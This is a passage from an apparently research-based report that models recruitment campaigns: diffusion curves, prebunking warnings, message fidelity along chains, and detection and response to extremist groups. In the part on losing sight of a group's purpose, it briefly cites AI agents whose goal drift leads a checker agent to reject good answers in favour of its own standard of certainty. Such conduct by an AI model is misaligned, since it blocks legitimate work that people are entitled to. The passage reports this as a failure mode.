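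dF/dt = (p + q·F)(1 − F)

F is the share of the pool that has joined. As *Marketing Percolation* explains, p stands for external influences such as advertising and q for internal ones such as word of mouth. Direct recruitment belongs in p, while chain recruitment and social proof belong in q.

Suppose p is 1% a month and q is 10% a month. At first, 1% of the pool joins each month, entirely because of outside influence. Once a tenth of the pool has joined, earlier recruits and outside influence are equally strong. The monthly intake peaks after 21 months, when 45% have joined. By the end, outside influence accounts for 24% of all recruits and earlier recruits for the other 76%.

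Members in this model influence others forever, so everyone in the pool eventually joins, and there is no threshold at R = 1. *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers* (2021) mentions a variant in which people stop influencing others after a while. If members in the example stop after eight months, R is 0.8 (10% × 8), and the group will stop growing soon after the advertising ends. A large q therefore doesn't prove that R exceeds one.

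A total that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again forms an S-shaped curve. According to *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell* (2019), the Bass model produces such a curve if q is larger than p, and a curve that flattens from the start if it is not. An S-shape doesn't prove imitation, because a recruiter who holds steadily more conversations until the pool runs low also produces one, even if no recruit influences anyone. The lack of an S-shape doesn't rule out imitation either, because the imitation may be weaker than the advertising.

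*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) uses such a curve, of monthly solar panel installations, to test three explanations: a constant tendency to install panels, contagion between households, and thresholds. Thresholds should have made the early acceleration follow a stable pattern, but the acceleration kept changing sign, so thresholds were probably not the main cause. Even a good fit with contagion wouldn't prove that neighbours persuaded each other, because prices and subsidies can change over the same months. A more direct test is to stop the advertising and see whether people keep joining.

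### Warnings as immunization

It makes no difference to R whether people are unavailable because they have joined or because a warning has put them off. If warnings fully protect a share v of the pool before recruitment begins, R falls to R(1 − v). *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) shows that no large outbreak can occur if this is one or less, so the share that needs protection is

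v = 1 − 1/R

To stop recruitment from growing, warnings must protect 9% of the pool if R is 1.1, 33% if it is 1.5 and 67% if it is 3. Protecting fewer people still helps. If R is 3 and warnings protect half the pool, R falls to 1.5 and 29% of the pool eventually joins instead of 94%. The warnings keep out more people than they protect because many unprotected people never meet a recruit.

Few warnings protect everyone who sees them. To stop recruitment, the share of the pool that sees a warning, multiplied by the share of those people it protects, must be at least 1 − 1/R. A warning that protects half of the people who see it can't stop recruitment with an R above two, even if the whole pool sees it.

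### How well inoculation works

Most recent research concerns inoculation, or "prebunking", which shows people a weak example of a manipulative message and explains the trick before they encounter real ones. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

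In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues tested a 19-second video about emotional manipulation on young British Instagram users. In a one-question quiz, 60% of viewers recognised the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The difference was just as large five months later. But only about 1% of invited users took the quiz. Only people who had chosen to watch at least half of the video counted as viewers, and the researchers couldn't assign people to the groups fully at random.

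People who can recognise manipulation when asked may still not resist it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed a similar video to people scrolling through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts made to test for emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the researchers used real posts or added artificial posts with other kinds of manipulation.

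Reaching enough people is also hard. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two video advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X) aimed at 967,640 users. The study found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared, but only about 7.5% of the sample could have seen the video because of how the platform matched advertisements to users. The result therefore shows more about coverage than about whether the video works.

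The Instagram video reduced the share of wrong answers from 62% to 40%, a relative drop of about 35%. If we generously assume that a warning would protect 35% of the people who saw it from recruitment, showing it to everyone in the pool could stop a campaign with an R of up to about 1.5. If only 7.5% of the pool saw it, the limit would be 1.03.

### How fast protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text about climate misinformation had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. A game's effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 in nine days, when it was no longer statistically significant. In the largest video experiment, 78% of the initial effect remained after 29 days. How much people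 remembered best predicted how long their resistance lasted, and a reminder of the video's content kept the effect at full strength. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

Estimates of how long the effect of videos about emotional manipulation lasts vary widely. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which it decayed within 48 hours, but it lasted a month in this experiment and five months on Instagram. The Instagram figure deserves the least weight because the researchers could not follow the same people over time, and those who answered the second quiz may have been the most motivated.

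If protection lasts a month, keeping a third of the pool protected means protecting a third of it again every month. For a pool of ten million and a warning that works on 35% of viewers, this would take about 9.5 million views a month, which would cost about $80,000 at the Instagram campaign's price of $8.25 per thousand views. Getting nearly everyone in the pool to watch the same warning every month is therefore a bigger obstacle than money.

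### Warnings about scams

Scammers, like recruiters, need people to act, so scam warnings are a closer comparison than quizzes about headlines. *A FRAUD AWARENESS MAIL CAMPAIGN SIGNIFICANTLY REDUCES RATES OF REVICTIMIZATION* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with older Americans who had already paid money to a mail scam. Some received a letter from the postal inspectors, others got the letter and five further mailings, and a control group got nothing. The mailings reduced the rate of repeat victimisation. This is some of the best evidence that warnings change behaviour, but the recipients had already lost money, so they had more reason than most to take a warning seriously.

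Warnings seem less effective while a scam is under way. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a single warning did not significantly change how suspicious people became during a simulated phone scam, though each group had only 30 people. One reason may be that emotional appeals can stop people from recalling a warning when they need it, as *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* suggests. If recruiters who are friends have the same effect, warnings may fail against the most effective ways of recruiting.

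Training can be narrow as well as short-lived. *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (2021) reports that training lasting under five minutes improved fraud detection only for the kind of message it covered, such as email, and that the benefit faded. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues found that the effect of short online lessons lasted at least three months after a reminder. In *ShieldUp!* (2025), people who played a game got better at spotting scams but also became temporarily warier of genuine offers. An honest charity that recruits in the same neighbourhood as a fraudulent one could therefore lose volunteers for a while.

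### Warnings attached to the message

X lets users write notes on misleading posts and shows a note once people with differing views have rated it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,757 posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced the reposts made after they appeared by 46%, enough to bring an R of up to 1.85 below one. They reduced total reposts by only 12%, because so much sharing had already happened. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced the total by 25%, and those that took more than 47 hours reduced it by 0.1%.

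The notes also shortened chains of reposts more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that people close to the author may share the author's beliefs or feel more loyal. In a recruitment campaign, a warning might likewise do more to stop chain recruitment among strangers than to change the minds of the recruiter's own followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) and *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) are consistent with this.

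Not all researchers find such large effects. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first estimated that Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% but later found no effect on engagement.

### Warnings that spread by themselves

People can pass on warnings as well as invitations, so a warning can have its own R. Suppose recruitment starts with one person, has an R of 1.5 and takes a week per generation. Two weeks later, somebody starts a warning with the same generation time but an R of 2. The newest generation of warned people overtakes that of recruits about three weeks after the warning starts, when each numbers about seven. If the warning starts after ten weeks instead, it takes about 14 weeks to catch up, and each generation then numbers about 17,500. Total recruits would by then have passed 50,000, so the warning would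 be too late for a pool of that size.

Warning a friend about a scam takes less effort than recruiting them into it, which should help warnings spread. But most things people share online have an R well below one, and warnings may be no different. Van der Linden and colleagues leave to future research whether people share the inoculation video. Software can also spread some warnings. X now automatically attaches existing notes to other posts that contain the same image or link, a change made after the period that Slaughter and colleagues studied.

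### Warnings that advertise the group

A warning can also introduce people to a group they had never heard of. If it halves the success rate but triples the number of people who come across the group, the group gains 50% more recruits. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that accounts can gain likes and followers after a note labels one of their posts misleading.

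In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, posts that received a note after more than 47 hours gained 14% more new views than they would have without one, but fewer new likes and reposts, so the extra attention did not bring extra support. Posts with few reposts before the note sometimes gained slightly more afterwards. The risk that a warning will advertise a group is therefore probably greatest while the group is still obscure, when it also has the fewest recruits to warn. Sending the warning only to people the group has already contacted, as the postal inspectors did with past victims, largely avoids this risk.

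## Loss of message and control along a recruitment chain

Depletion, dropout and warnings limit how many people join, but a founder also needs later recruits to believe and do roughly what the founder had in mind. If a woman joins a pacifist group through a friend of a friend and thinks it approves of smashing shop windows, the group's message has been lost along the chain. The group can also lose control of a recruit who understands its principles but smashes a window anyway.

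### A growing movement with a shrinking core

Fidelity, or f, is the chance that a recruit holds the original message and aims, given that their recruiter did. If a founder directly recruits N people who all understand the message, generation k contains N·R^k people on average. The message has to survive k steps to reach them, which has probability f^k, so

on-message recruits in generation k = N·(R·f)^k

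The movement grows if R is above one, but the part useful to the founder grows only if R·f is also above one. The table starts with 100 direct recruits and an R of 1.5.

| Generation | All recruits | On message if f is 0.8 | On message if f is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 759 | 249 | 59 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 619 | 35 |

If f is 0.8, each generation has 1.2 times as many on-message recruits as the last. If f is 0.6, it has only 0.9 times as many, so the number of on-message recruits shrinks toward zero while the movement as a whole keeps growing. The founder then gets a total of 1,000 on-message recruits (100/(1 − 0.9)), however large the movement becomes.

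The core grows only if f exceeds 1/R. When R is 3, the core can still grow if nearly two in three recruits get the message wrong. When R is 1.02, the value fitted to the Labour Party's post-war recruiters, the core shrinks if more than 2% of recruits get it wrong.

The formula treats recruits as either on message or off it. It also assumes that f is the same at every step, that on-message recruits bring in R people each, and that nobody recovers the message once their recruiter has lost it. The last assumption matters most. Suppose f is 0.6, but people who join through an off-message member still have a 10% chance of ending up on message, perhaps because they read the founder's book. If both kinds of member recruit equally well, the on-message share stops falling at 20%, where losses and recoveries balance. Because the movement grows by half each generation, the on-message core then grows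 at the same rate. Without recovery, the core would shrink even if f rose to 0.65, because R·f would still be below one.

### What people change when they retell something

In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how pictures and stories change as they pass from person to person. In one series, 18 people each redrew the previous person's picture from memory, and a drawing of an owl became a drawing of a cat. In another experiment, British participants retold a Native American story, which gradually changed to fit their own culture.

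Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied the method to 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen came up in the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heavy at the first two positions, after which each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

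Even so, f may be below 0.8, because a message may have several essential points. If it has three, and each independently survives a step 80% of the time, f is 0.51. A movement with an R of 1.5 would then lose its core, but would keep it if its message had only one essential point.

Speakers passed on their overall judgement of triclosan more reliably than the facts. Negative statements lasted longer along the chain than positive ones, and people shifted the message towards what they already thought. Listeners moved their own views a little less than halfway towards the view they heard. In simulations based on these results, a message could strengthen a group's existing bias even though it had originally supported the opposite view. Likewise, if a founder recruits among people angry at the government, later recruits may share that anger without adopting the founder's programme.

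What people learn from a retelling also depends on who retells it. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) had Americans read either a news article about politics or another person's message about that article. Those who read the message learned significantly less, unless its writer was both knowledgeable and politically like-minded. In that case they learned the same facts as readers of the article but still judged them differently. Such informants may be hard to find, since Carlson (2019), in a blog post about the research, mentions early findings that people avoid discussing politics with those who know more than they do.

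A movement would probably lose its message more slowly than these experiments suggest. The participants heard about the topic once, from one person, and had little reason to care about it, while recruits may spend months among members who correct them. But unlike the participants, recruits have a motive to say whatever will get a friend to join.

### Mutating posts on Facebook

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, followed 4,087 texts that people copied and pasted on Facebook more than 460 million times. One text began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it as their status. About 89% of its copies were exact. At that rate, the chance that a text still matches the original word for word falls to about half after six successive copies.

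Most edits were harmless, such as asking people to keep the text up for "the next 24 hours" instead of the rest of the day, so 0.89 underestimates f for this text. A few edits reversed the text's meaning. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, people who posted the health care versions averaged −0.87, but a version saying that no one should die because the government is involved with health care appealed to people who averaged +0.88. Counting every copy as support for the original cause would therefore have counted some opponents as supporters.

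### Chains of language models

Software makes it possible to study much longer chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through 100 successive runs of a language model, each told to share the important parts with the next. They repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts and other details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable. If the early rate of loss had continued, only about a tenth of one detail would have remained at the end.

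Later recruits may pass a message on more accurately than earlier ones, because the parts most easily lost are already gone. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. A movement might lose most of its founder's doctrine within a few generations and then pass on a simple version for decades. This helps the founder only if the simple version includes what the founder cares about.

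The models also shifted the texts towards moderate confidence and little emotion, whether they started out angry or calm, sure or unsure. The people who discussed triclosan, by contrast, made the message more alarming. Human readers found the texts at the end of the chains more credible but remembered fewer facts from them.

Instructions strongly affect how much a message changes along a chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models. Texts converged more strongly on a common style when the models had to continue them than when they had to rephrase them without changing the meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models repeatedly translate news stories out of English and back. One story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car.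 After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for an accident and an explosion. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the models' choice of words slowed the distortion.

Newer models may lose less of a message when they relay it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested models that saw only the previous model's account of twelve invented facts. For the strongest models, making each step more demanding changed fidelity by at most 1.8 points. But as the title suggests, a model that relays a message faithfully doesn't necessarily restore what was already lost, and it also passes on earlier mistakes. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that a wrong message from another model could make a model abandon up to 32% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, even though it had enough evidence to answer correctly.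 Recruits may similarly defer to their recruiter even when they can read the founder's own words. However, none of these models was trying to persuade anyone, and a recruiter would have more reason than a summariser to keep the emotion in a message.

### Instructions that don't reach the bottom

A founder can lose control of a recruitment chain even if every member still holds the founder's beliefs. If everyone recruits two people for ten generations, the chain has 2,047 members. If members pass the founder's instruction to each of their recruits 90% of the time, it reaches only 39% of the members on average, because most of them are many steps away from the founder and each failure also cuts off everyone below.

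The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this problem for companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), citing Bartlett's experiments as evidence that accounts change as they pass between people. In his model, each manager supervises s people, and each layer carries out only a share α of what the layer above intended. A company with n layers has s^(n−1) workers at the bottom, and their useful output is proportional to

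(α·s)^(n−1)

This has the same form as the formula for on-message recruits, with s in place of R and α in place of f. Managers usually supervise at least five people, so α·s is well above one and an extra layer always adds output. But each extra layer multiplies the wage bill by s and useful output by only α·s, so the labour cost of a unit of output rises by a factor of 1/α. If α is 0.9, five extra layers raise that cost by 69%. At some size, the company costs more to run than it earns.

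A recruiter who pays for recruits has the same problem. If each recruit costs $50 and f is 0.8, an on-message recruit in the fifth generation costs about $153. A higher R may also lower f. A manager with more subordinates has less time to supervise each one, and a member who brings in 15 people has less time to teach each of them than a member who brings in two.

Companies can at least watch and dismiss their employees. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders often can't do so safely. Their operatives may want more violence than the leaders think wise, or keep some of the money for themselves. To check on them, leaders need reports, receipts and regular messages, and the police can use any of these they find. Leaders therefore have to choose between keeping control of the group and keeping it hard to detect.

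Al-Qaeda's leaders struggled to control their branch in Iraq. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to the branch's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. He questioned Zarqawi's attacks on Shia Muslims and urged him to stop publicising the killing of hostages. The attacks on Shia continued. The US government obtained the letter and published it within months, so the attempt at control also exposed the leadership's private criticism of the branch.

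Members may also lose sight of the group's purpose while doing their own jobs. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, called goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, a program assigned to check other programs' answers may reject good ones because it prioritizes its own standard of certainty over finishing the task. A recruiter can make a similar mistake by signing up people who will never do anything for the cause.

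### Sellers who overpromise and churches that split

Multi-level marketing companies have written rules about what their sellers may promise, but sellers often go further. In April 2020 the FTC sent warning letters to ten of these companies about claims that they or their sellers were making. Some of the claims were that products could treat or prevent COVID-19, and others were that people who had lost income in the pandemic could earn a good living by joining. The FTC holds companies responsible for what their sellers claim.

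It is unclear how much of this is a loss of control. A seller who exaggerates may bring in more people, and the company earns money from them, so it has a reason not to enforce its rules strictly. Frequent breaches are therefore weaker evidence of poor control than they seem. The FTC's letters weaken this incentive, because the company may now lose money over claims that it would once only have profited from.

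Religious schisms also make it hard to decide who left the original message. In 1890 the Mormon church's president announced that the church would stop sanctioning new plural marriages. Some members continued the practice, and their successors formed separate churches. The church's leaders considered these members disobedient, but the members believed they were keeping to the founder's teaching and that the leaders had abandoned it. An estimate of f therefore depends on whether we compare recruits with the movement's founder or with its current leaders.

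A movement can also lose control without any change in belief. Joseph Smith, the Mormons' founder, died in 1844 without an undisputed successor, and several rivals each led away part of his following. Their followers largely shared the same scriptures and memories of Smith, but they no longer had one leader they would all obey.

### Ways to keep recruits on message, and what they cost

The oldest remedy is a fixed text. Paul wrote to Christian congregations in Galatia because they were turning to other teachers, and later congregations copied his letters and read them aloud. Members who have drifted off message can use a text to return to it, which can save the core in the example with 10% recovery. Facebook's "Share" button makes exact copies automatically. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) argues that the copying and pasting Adamic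 and colleagues studied no longer makes sense on networks with such a button. But readers can still disagree about what an exact copy means, and a text written for one audience may put off another.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested what happens when someone late in a chain sees the original text. In 14 chains, people passed on written messages about nuclear energy or food additives, starting from balanced articles. Each chain split into two branches after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the previous message. This person distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, and introduced more statements that had been missing from the previous message. In the nuclear energy chains, however, the sixth person's message was still significantly more negative than the first person's. With only seven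 chains on each topic, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that a founder's text can restore facts without undoing the attitude that recruits absorbed from whoever recruited them.

Scripts specify exactly what recruits should say. The experiments with language models suggest that narrow instructions slow drift, but a friend who recites a script may be less persuasive than one who explains why she joined. Suppose a script raises f from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers R from 1.5 to 1.2. R·f rises from 0.9 to 1.08, so the core begins to grow, though the movement as a whole grows more slowly. If R fell to 1.1 instead, R·f would be 0.99 and the core would still shrink. Identical wording also makes a campaign easier to recognise, as it did with the older networks of fake accounts.

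With a central broadcast, such as an email to all members or a weekly video, everyone hears the founder directly, which helps preserve both the message and the founder's control. But the founder needs either a list of members, which police can seize, or a public channel, which a platform can close and opponents can monitor.

Direct contact with every member does the most to catch misunderstandings, because members can ask questions and the founder can see whether they act on the answers. It also takes the most time. A half-hour conversation with each member once a month takes 500 hours a month for 1,000 members, about three full-time jobs, and 5,000 hours for 10,000. Chain recruitment lets a movement grow without more work from its founder, but talking to every member makes the founder's work grow with the membership again. The founder could delegate the conversations, but the delegates would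 form a new hierarchy with its own α. Chatbots could hold the conversations much more cheaply, although personas that pass from one user's chatbot to another's may change as they spread.

Shapiro's argument implies that most of these remedies make a secretive movement more likely to be exposed. The movement may therefore accept a low f while it is small and vulnerable, which is also when its earliest recruits set the message for everyone who joins through them.

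### Changes that help a movement spread

Some changes make a message more attractive, so a movement may spread further because its members are free to alter it. The health care text reached conservatives only after people had rewritten it. Across all the Facebook texts, versions that challenged readers by predicting that most wouldn't copy the text averaged about 11 copies, compared with seven for all versions. WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, a summary of Carlson's later book, reports that political news becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from person to person, but also more mobilising. If that holds for recruitment, retelling that lowers f could also raise R.

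A change to the message could even rescue a dying movement. Suppose a founder has 100 direct recruits, R is 0.9, and 5% of recruits get the message wrong. Before the original version dies out, about 31 people will have joined with an altered version after being recruited by someone with the original. If one in 100 altered versions has an R of 1.3, there is roughly a 12% chance that such a version appears and takes off. Alexander and Day studied the biological counterpart in emerging pathogens, where an infection that can't sustain itself lasts long enough to evolve into one that can.

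Most changes have no such benefit. Adamic and colleagues found that texts that mutated more often were copied neither more nor less overall, and that most versions spread about as well as the ones they came from. Altering a text on Facebook also has no downside, whereas changing a church's teaching may drive existing members away.

A change that helps the group grow may not help the founder. If the pacifist group triples in size because its new members like breaking windows, the founder has more followers, but fewer of them are pacifists. A low f protects people from a founder with harmful aims, but it also allows a harmless founder to start a harmful movement.

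## Growth against detection and response

Even a movement that keeps its message and finds new people to approach can fail because somebody stops it. Somebody has to notice the recruiting, somebody with the power to stop it has to decide to act, and the action has to work. Suppose a teacher finds out in March that a violent group is recruiting her pupils, the police open an investigation in April, and a court bans the group in June. The response latency is the three months between the teacher's discovery and the ban, and the group can recruit throughout.

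Detection often leads to no action, because most recruiting is legal. Churches and political parties advertise for members. Herbalife had recruited openly for 36 years when the FTC made it change how it paid its American distributors, and it kept recruiting afterwards. Detection therefore matters mainly for groups that someone has the right and the will to stop.

### The race between growth and exposure

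Suppose each member has a constant chance h per week of exposing the group, perhaps by talking carelessly. The group starts with one member and grows at rate r, so it has e^(rt) members after t weeks. The chance that it is still secret when it reaches N members is

e^(−h(N − 1)/r)

The exponent adds up the risk from every member in every week so far. Setting the whole expression to one half gives

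median size at detection = 1 + r·ln 2/h

During the response latency L, the group grows by a factor of e^(rL). The table uses illustrative numbers, with h set to 0.001 per week.

| Growth | Median size at detection | Size if action takes 6 weeks | Size if action takes 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new members a week | 118 | 178 | 238 |
| Doubling every four weeks | 121 | 343 | 969 |
| Doubling every week | 481 | 31,000 | 2 million |

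The group that doubles weekly is typically detected after nine weeks, compared with 28 weeks for the group that doubles every four weeks. The faster group is larger when it is detected because its members have had less time to reveal it. But most of the difference in size between the two groups arises after detection. In 12 weeks, the slower group doubles three times and the faster one doubles 12 times, unless it runs out of people first.

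For a fast-growing group, acting sooner therefore helps far more than watching more closely. If investigators doubled h, the group that doubles every week would be half as large when they detected it, and so half as large in the end, at about a million members. Acting one week sooner would also halve its final size. Acting six weeks sooner would divide its final size by 64, but would make the group that adds ten people a week only 60 people smaller.

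Luck also matters. One in ten of the groups that double weekly would pass 1,600 members before anyone noticed.

The result changes if the risk of detection comes from people who refuse to join. With a success rate of 4%, a group gets 24 refusals for each recruit. If each refusal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the group, the median size at detection is about 290 recruits. Faster growth doesn't change this size, because refusals also accumulate faster. The speed of growth then matters only in the delay between detection and response.

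### How long do secrets last?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to measure something close to h, the chance that a person who knows a secret will reveal it. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. These were the internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave leak rates of about four in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, a secret kept by about 2,500 people would have a 95% chance of lasting five years, and one kept by about 1,250 would have the same chance of lasting ten.

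Even the highest of these rates is only about 1/200 of the rate in the table. At this lower rate, a group that doubled every week would have about 100,000 members at the median time of detection, instead of 481. Recruiters probably give themselves away much faster than government employees do, because they have to approach outsiders. Still, the comparison shows that a forecast of a group's size at detection could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

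Grimes's estimates may also be wrong in either direction. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, which makes the leak rate too low. But he studied only secrets that came out, which may make it too high, as he acknowledges. Nobody can count the conspiracies that were never exposed, and *Do conspiracies tend to fail*, a philosophical critique of his paper, cites David Coady's objection that there is no reason to believe conspiracies usually get exposed.

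His original formula also failed for groups whose size changes, because it implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the people who knew it died. Readers criticised its mathematics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The conclusions about groups of constant size did not change. But the new formula still limits the rate of exposure to one per year, no matter how many people know the secret, so it would understate the risk to a very large group.

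### Stopping recruits one at a time

In the race, one action can stop a whole group. Often, though, the police or a platform can stop only individual members, who may already have recruited others. Epidemiologists have the same problem with patients who infect people before they feel ill.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, define θ as the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never have any. Even if doctors isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, each patient has already infected R·θ others on average. Isolation alone can therefore control an outbreak only if

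θ < 1/R

If R is 3 and every patient is perfectly isolated when symptoms start, an outbreak dies out when 20% of transmission happens before symptoms, because each patient infects only 0.6 people on average. The outbreak grows if that share is 50%, since each patient then infects 1.5 people before isolation.

| Infection | R | θ | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
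| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | Isolation works if combined with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | Both would have done little early in the pandemic |

*Estimates from Fraser and colleagues. The SARS range for R comes from Hong Kong; other estimates ranged from just over 1 to 7.*

HIV is harder to contain than smallpox even though it has a lower R, because people pass it on for years before they know they have it. By the same reasoning, a group whose members recruit quietly for years could be harder to stop than one that recruits faster but attracts attention immediately.

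For recruitment, θ is the share of a recruit's potential recruiting that happens before anyone stops them, including any during the delay in responding. If a recruit would have brought in people at a steady pace for ten months and the police stop them after six, θ is 0.6.

However, θ can also rise because control is improving. Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020), in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, found that the average delay before patients reached hospital fell from about 6.5 days to two during January 2020. If 10% of transmission originally came from people with few symptoms, halving the delay would raise that share to 18%, because patients with clear symptoms would infect fewer people. Likewise, if undetected members start to account for more of a group's recruiting, the police may be stopping the others sooner.

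### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracers try to find and isolate the people a patient has already infected before those people infect others. According to Fraser and colleagues, tracing can reduce transmission by up to another factor of four if isolation is more than 90% effective. Tracing helps most at intermediate values of θ, since isolation alone is enough when θ is very low and tracing helps less when θ is very high.

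Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, calculated how many contacts tracers must find to control an epidemic. If patients infect an average of R = 1.5 people before detection, and tracing works mainly by reaching those people before they become infectious, tracers must find at least a third of them. This share, 1 − 1/R, is also the share of a pool that warnings must protect. But timing can matter more than coverage. In the model, tracing barely worked for influenza even without delays, and it failed once reaching contacts took a tenth as long as detecting patients.

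Tracing can also go backwards, to whoever infected the patient. Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, simulated this for COVID-19 with an R of 2.5. Tracing only the people a patient might have infected lowered R by up to 0.24. Tracing in both directions doubled the reduction, and looking back six days before symptoms instead of two lowered R by up to another 0.42. Backward tracing is especially useful when a few people cause most infections, because anyone they infected can lead tracers to them. It could work well for recruitment too, since most recruits know who recruited them, though they may refuse to say.

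Tracing takes people and time, so it can fail when a group gets too large. A team that can investigate 100 recruits a week can keep up with a group that adds 50. If that number doubles twice, to 200 a week, half of the new recruits escape investigation. A large group could therefore have a higher R than when it was small, even if its members were no more persuasive.

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues discuss this loss of capacity in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), as one of many practical influences on control. They regard R and θ as a useful rule of thumb, but stress that whether an outbreak can be controlled also depends on what "under control" means. Public health officials may want to eliminate a disease locally, bring R below one, or keep severe cases at a manageable level. Similarly, a government might tolerate an extremist group that recruits a few people a year,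 as long as its members don't commit violence.

### Recruits are not patients

Recruits can decide how much to reveal, whereas patients can't choose when their symptoms appear. Isolating a patient prevents most further infections from that person, but a banned user may open another account, and an arrest may give a movement a martyr. Cherif, Yoshioka and colleagues (2009) point out in *Terrorism* that an ideology can spread without personal contact, for example through radical sermons online. Those sermons remain available after the person who recommended them is removed.

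Mistakes also do more harm in policing than in quarantine. A healthy person who is quarantined loses two weeks. If the police treat an innocent friend of a recruit as a suspect, they may create the sense of injustice that the group needs to recruit that friend. The police also need a legal reason to act, and inviting someone to a meeting is rarely a crime.

However, joining a violent movement can take much longer than catching a virus. Cherif and colleagues estimated from a New York police study of ten Islamist groups that members spent an average of about three years exploring the ideology and nearly two more as partly committed followers, although the process seemed to be getting faster. If a group doubles every two years, it grows by only 8% during a 12-week response delay.

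### Shutting down pro-ISIS groups

On social media, researchers can observe both how extreme groups grow and how platforms respond. Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *New Online Ecology of Adversarial Aggregates*, tracked 196 groups that supported the terrorist organisation Islamic State (ISIS) on VKontakte, a Russian social network, during the first eight months of 2015. The groups had 108,086 followers in total. The researchers chose VKontakte because Facebook shut such groups down almost immediately. According to *Individual heterogeneity generates explosive system network dynamics* (2017), VKontakte appealed to extreme groups partly because it responded more slowly, which gave them time to attract followers.

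Plotted over time, the size of a typical group looked like a shark's fin, rising as people joined and dropping to zero when someone shut the group down. Johnson and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which followers join groups, groups merge, and moderators or hackers occasionally break one up. Larger groups are more likely both to gain followers and to be shut down.

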